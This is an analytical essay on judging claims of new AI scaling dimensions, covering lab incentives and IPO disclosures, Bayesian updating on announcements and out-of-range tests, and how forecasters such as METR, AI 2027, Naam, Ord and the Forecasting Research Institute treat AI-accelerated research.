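Most of the optimists were speaking for companies that need a lot of money. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out in November 2024 that executives at AI companies want investors to believe in rapid progress because their companies lose money. The sums are now much larger. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) cites reports that the share offering could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a claim that raised the valuation by 1% would be worth $20 billion to shareholders, more than the company's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, which makes sense only if adding compute remains worthwhile.

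Claims of progress can also attract researchers, who often want to work where results are coming fastest. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, and Vinyals called post-training "a total greenfield" while praising his team. Meta's and Vinyals's statements would work as recruiting pitches, though they were not necessarily intended that way.

Huang has an interest in selling chips, and customers might buy fewer for pretraining if they believed it had stalled. A scaling law for inference gives them another reason to buy, and Huang said it had helped to make demand for Nvidia's latest chip "incredibly high". But Hu and Tong report that Nvidia could face more competition in inference than in training. By November 2024 the limits of scaling also mattered to Nvidia's largest customers. *Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (2024) quotes Satya Nadella,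 Microsoft's chief executive, asking whether scaling laws had hit a wall.

Sceptics have incentives as well. When Sutskever said that pretraining had plateaued, he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far less money than OpenAI. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that this view suited him, since a company that can't afford the largest training runs benefits if investors think they are no longer worthwhile. LeCun now has a start-up, AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to large language models. Marcus sells no rival system, but he has defended the same thesis in public since 2022, and admitting a mistake would do some damage to his reputation. Rivalry can also push companies towards bolder claims. In October 2024 an OpenAI executive said that by the time competitors caught up, his company would try to be "three more steps ahead".

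OpenAI had a strong motive to promote o1, and Brown's claim about it came true. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it affects how much a listener can learn from hearing the claim.

### Why statements against interest carry more weight

If an executive would announce good results 90% of the time when they are good and 60% of the time when they are mediocre, the announcement is weak evidence, since it is only 1.5 times as likely after good results as after mediocre ones. An admission of disappointment would be stronger evidence if the same executive would make one 30% of the time after poor results and 2% of the time after good ones, a ratio of 15 to 1.

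Several statements in this history went against the speaker's own interests. Brown complained about "vague AI hype" while his own company benefited from it, and in 2026 he gave swarms less than a tenth of the credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" and that he was betting they would continue but was not certain. LeCun said that scaling language models would not be enough while he was still at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He had more to lose by saying so then than he would now, although the claim also favoured his own line of research.

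Some admissions only appear to hurt the company making them. A company may lower expectations shortly before a release so that the product seems better by comparison. The staff who talked to Bloomberg made damaging claims about their employers, but they were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they had a grievance or a competing project to promote. Their account is more convincing because similar stories came from three companies and later releases broadly matched those stories.

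### How a share offering changes what companies say

A specific claim about scaling would deserve more weight in a securities registration statement than in a social media post. A company has to file this document to sell shares to the American public, and investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if it contains a materially false statement or leaves out an important fact. Regulators may also ask the company to substantiate its business claims before the sale, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains.

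The law can also make a company's statements less informative. In the version of Anthropic's prospectus that investors saw in September, about 80 of the 261 pages were about risks. Admitting a risk there is hardly against the company's interest, because the warning protects it from later lawsuits. Lawyers would include many of the same warnings whether or not the company expected its models to stop improving.

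Companies may also present the same plan differently to different audiences. Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down, but thezvi points out that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In a longer reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he finds that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic thus told investors mainly that progress would continue, while Amodei told the public that it should slow down. The two messages can be consistent, since Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together, but neither includes a scaling curve.

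OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public in June, but Altman has ruled out listing this year, which may have made it easier for the company to publish its pretraining losses in November. Anthropic is still in its quiet period, so its silence about its own pretraining losses is very weak evidence of how good they are.

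## How should a forecaster weigh a new claim?

An announcement of a new scaling dimension without supporting evidence should change a forecast only slightly, because laboratories often make such announcements even when the claim is false. A curve that has correctly predicted results outside the range it was fitted to justifies a much larger change. But even a real new dimension may only keep progress on its existing trend, because earlier new dimensions helped produce that trend.

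### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Nobody can test the statement that agent swarms are a new scaling law, because it gives no measure, range or deadline. A forecaster could replace it with this one:

*On 200 research tasks chosen in advance, a curve fitted to swarms of 1 to 100 agents will predict the score of a 1,000-agent swarm to within three points. That swarm will also score at least five points more than one agent using the same number of tokens. A laboratory will publish both results by the end of 2027.*

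The comparison with one agent matters because without it, a swarm that only does more work would pass the test. The deadline has to be the latest date by which the predicted result should appear. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". That is an earliest date, so the prediction wouldn't be proved wrong if no such advances came in 2027. He also didn't say how many advances would count as an avalanche.

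A laboratory may also never run the test, or may not publish the result. The forecaster should then leave the question open instead of counting the claim as failed, and should estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true and how likely the public is to find out.

The claim that matters is that a new input is a scaling dimension, but it often gets mixed up with weaker claims. A forecaster might be 95% sure that a laboratory's new model is better than its last, 80% sure that more of the new input helps that model, and only 30% sure that the input is a scaling dimension. Scores published on launch day mostly support the first claim.

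### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise a probability when evidence arrives. This takes a starting probability, called the prior, and an estimate of how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true and if it were false. Two of the six candidates discussed so far, reinforcement learning and inference compute, have a reasonable case, which suggests a prior of about 30%. Six cases are too few to settle that figure, so it is only an illustration, as are the other numbers below.

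Suppose laboratories have tried 100 inputs, 30 of which are scaling dimensions, and they announce a new dimension for 90% of those 30 and 60% of the other 70. They would make 27 true announcements and 42 false ones, so an announced claim would have a 39% chance of being true (27 out of 69).

Now suppose a laboratory publishes a curve that has passed an out-of-range test, which happens for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Among 30 true claims and 70 false ones, 18 true claims and 7 false ones would have such a curve, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 72%. The table shows how much this result depends on the prior.

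| Prior | After an announcement | After a passed out-of-range test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |

The value of the test depends on how hard it was to pass. If the larger run used only twice the compute of the runs used in the fit, perhaps 40% of false claims would pass too. The likelihood ratio would then be 60 to 40, the same as for an announcement.

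How much the absence of a published test should lower a forecaster's probability depends on how often laboratories publish. With the figures above, the probability would fall from 30% to 16%. But laboratories have commercial reasons to publish very little. If they published such a curve for only 6% of true claims and 1% of false ones, its absence would lower the probability only to 29%, while a published curve would still raise it to 72%. These publication rates are closer to how the leading laboratories behave than the earlier ones.

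### Five employees and one experiment

Suppose five employees of a laboratory say in public that a new input works. A forecaster who treated each statement as a separate announcement would apply the ratio of 1.5 five times and go from 30% to 76%, which is higher than the forecast would be after a passed out-of-range test. That would be a mistake if all five had seen the same internal chart. A misleading chart would have misled all of them, so the other four statements add almost nothing to the first.

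A forecaster can check whether the second piece of evidence could have come out differently if the first was wrong. Evidence from an employee who ran a separate experiment passes this check at least partly. So does evidence from a rival laboratory with its own models, although both companies may have the same reasons to exaggerate.

News coverage can also make one finding look like several. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* both report METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic, so they count as one finding. As thezvi explains, METR's 1.9-fold speed-up is an update of the 1.7-fold figure in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

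Impressions shared by colleagues are also weak evidence because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own survey of AI users (2026) found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated such gains.

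### What the trend already contains

Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Its scores for OpenAI's best models rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

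A forecaster who extends this trend by 14 points for the coming year, then adds 5 points because a laboratory has announced a new dimension, may be counting the same kind of progress twice. Reasoning models, more RL, longer answers and the first large swarms all arrived while the index was rising by 14 points a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's improvements had come largely without larger training runs. If progress depends on a supply of new inputs, the next one may only sustain the trend rather than add to it.

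METR's time horizons offer less independent support than they seem to. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. But METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models of 2026 have reached that limit. Some analysts therefore estimate the horizon from the index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the rule gives a doubling every 4.3 months. Because this estimate is calculated from the index, citing it alongside the index adds no independent evidence.

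### Did a new dimension bend the trend in 2024?

A good objection to this caution is that one new dimension may already have doubled the pace of progress, and another might do so again. *METR Time Horizons* reports that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared.

The four measures that Epoch AI tested support the objection only in part. Three of them accelerated, and the best description of those three was two straight trends, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. The fourth measure, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

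The dates also weaken the objection. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several months after the apparent change of pace. An estimate based on a few models could easily be off by that much, or laboratories may have been using more RL before they released anything called a reasoning model. Still, the timing doesn't single out reasoning models as the cause.

New inputs can surprise people on particular tests. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2%. Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress* quotes Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying the result was far better than his team had expected so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had expected it to take more than a year. Both knew the field well, so a forecaster should leave room for jumps on individual benchmarks even when expecting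 the broader index to stay on trend.

The index has sped up much less with the later claims. When long-running agents and swarms arrived in 2026, its pace rose from about 14 points a year to about 16, and part of that difference may come from the choice of models and dates. So the record contains one large change of pace, which coincided with two new inputs that reinforced each other and that developers had barely used before. That is enough reason to take the possibility of a second change seriously, but not to expect one with every new claim.

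The effect of a new input would also take time to notice. If it added 4 points a year and individual models scattered by 2 points around the trend, the first six months would show no clear change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) gave the same warning about Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos looked like an acceleration, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused its gains.

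### From a belief to a forecast

A new dimension can add to the existing inputs or replace one that is fading. An input can also give a real gain and then saturate within a year or two, in which case it wasn't a scaling dimension. The table shows how many points the index would gain over three years in each case. It assumes that the older inputs either keep giving 14 points a year or fade to 8, close to the pace before 2024. It also assumes that the new input gives 6 points a year, slightly less than the 2024 speed-up added.

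| New input | Older inputs hold at 14 points a year | Older inputs fade to 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps adding 6 points a year | 60 (addition) | 42 (replacement) |
| Adds 6 points once, then saturates | 48 | 30 |
| Adds nothing | 42 | 24 |

Extending the trend by three years gives 42 points. In the replacement case the claim is true, and the forecast is still 42.

To combine the cases, suppose the older inputs are equally likely to hold or fade. If the new input isn't a dimension, suppose it is equally likely to saturate or add nothing. With the prior of 30%, the average forecast is 40.5 points. The announcement raises it to 41.9, a gain equal to about five weeks of progress at the current pace. A passed out-of-range test raises it from 40.5 to 46.8, or a little over five months of progress.

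Learning that the older inputs were contributing less would change the forecast more than either, cutting it from 40.5 points to 31.5 with the prior unchanged. A forecaster may therefore learn more from signs that RL or pretraining is slowing down than from the announcement of a new scaling dimension.

High costs can lead to saturation in any row of the table. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's o3 cost between $17 and thousands of dollars per problem on the ARC-AGI benchmark, while people could solve the same problems for $5 to $10. Even if costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a problem that costs $1,000 to solve would take two to three years to reach $10.

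Developers also have to pay for each further increase. If spending on an input starts at 5% of a company's revenue and grows tenfold every year while revenue grows fourfold, it will take 31% of revenue after two years and 78% after three. Revenue has been growing about that fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. It describes growth as often a series of stacked S-curves, with one product taking off as another matures, and notes that the surge from coding agents could settle down as the one after ChatGPT did. An input that looks affordable during such a surge might not be afterwards.

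### Does AI-run research find new inputs faster?

If AI speeds up research, laboratories might discover new dimensions more often, and the older record would be a poor guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but badly at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

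The extra activity is much larger than the extra progress, as far as anyone can measure either. The two companies' estimates in the table cover different periods, so the exact ratios between them mean little.

| Measure | Company | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used per researcher | OpenAI | 124× |
| Productivity, as staff see it | Anthropic | 12× |
| Code added per day | Anthropic | 8× |
| Pace of improvement on a benchmark index | Anthropic | 1.9× |
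| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | 1.6× |

Naam compares the two OpenAI figures and concludes that the returns to AI activity diminish steeply. The comparison leaves out quality, since agents may help researchers run better experiments as well as more of them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the increase in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though he says others at METR disagree. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that OpenAI's activity figures do not establish faster scientific progress.

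One reason for the gap is that research has many steps. If agents make half of the work ten times as fast and leave the other half unchanged, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

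METR's review is the best evidence that the pace of progress has changed. METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for the rise from 1 to about 1.7. Infobae adds that the baseline years may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the measured acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with the leaders for part of the period, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so spending on staff, experiments and agents could still have contributed.

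None of this shows that AI is finding new scaling dimensions. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Pretraining was a partial exception, because specialists there had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. CNA reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

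Faster testing also produces more false discoveries. In the earlier example of ten useless changes, chance made the best one look about three points better than the original. With a hundred, the best would look about five points better. Agents that test ten times as many ideas will therefore find more true dimensions, if any exist, and false ones that look more convincing. A forecaster can expect more announcements without raising the prior probability that each one is true.

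A forecaster risks counting the speed-up twice. Anthropic's recent trend already includes whatever its agents have contributed, so a forecast can either extend that faster trend or start from the older one and add an estimate for AI-assisted research, but it shouldn't do both.

### How four forecasters treat the question

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the trend in time horizons and assumes that automated coding will speed up AI research. Its forecast has no separate term for a new scaling dimension, because the trend and the feedback from automated coding are supposed to already reflect any such dimension. Naam reports that in the group's fast scenario, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. He estimates that the real research tasks AI can do reliably are less than a hundredth as long. *AI 2027* had said that benchmark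 tasks and real work might differ widely, but not by how much. Although the scenario may overestimate what agents can do alone, it may underestimate how much they speed up research, since thezvi judges METR's twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

Naam relies on data from real work. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, but this finding depends heavily on the 80% threshold. The table shows what OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply if success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer.

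| Month | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled in about five months, fairly close to the trend on METR's benchmark, while the horizon at 80% barely moved. Both columns are extrapolated to tasks shorter than those in the data, the 80% column by a long way, and researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. But Naam's figures are compatible with rapid progress, because agents can get much better at long tasks while still failing at a fifth of short ones. METR's benchmark has a similar gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

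In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain runaway progress. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Ord's method is the closest to the procedure described here, because he estimates a slope and a cost for each input separately. It shows where returns are running out, but it can't include an input that nobody has measured yet. In October 2025 he judged that RL had few cheap gains left. The index kept rising at the same pace over the following year, helped by renewed progress in pretraining. His prediction of a noticeable slowdown from 2027 is still unresolved.

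In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines how fast self-improving AI could progress and stresses the time each round of the feedback loop takes. If each round doubled a system's ability, and the rounds took 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. But if no round could take less than 3 months, because a large training run takes that long, progress would settle at four doublings a year, which is extremely fast but not a runaway. A new scaling dimension would add to each round's gain without necessarily making the rounds shorter.

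The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, for probabilities and reports the median. This method requires no theory of scaling and keeps one person's favourite model from dominating. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median year for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To qualify, an AI has to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Panel members read the same papers and news, so a large panel may contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members.
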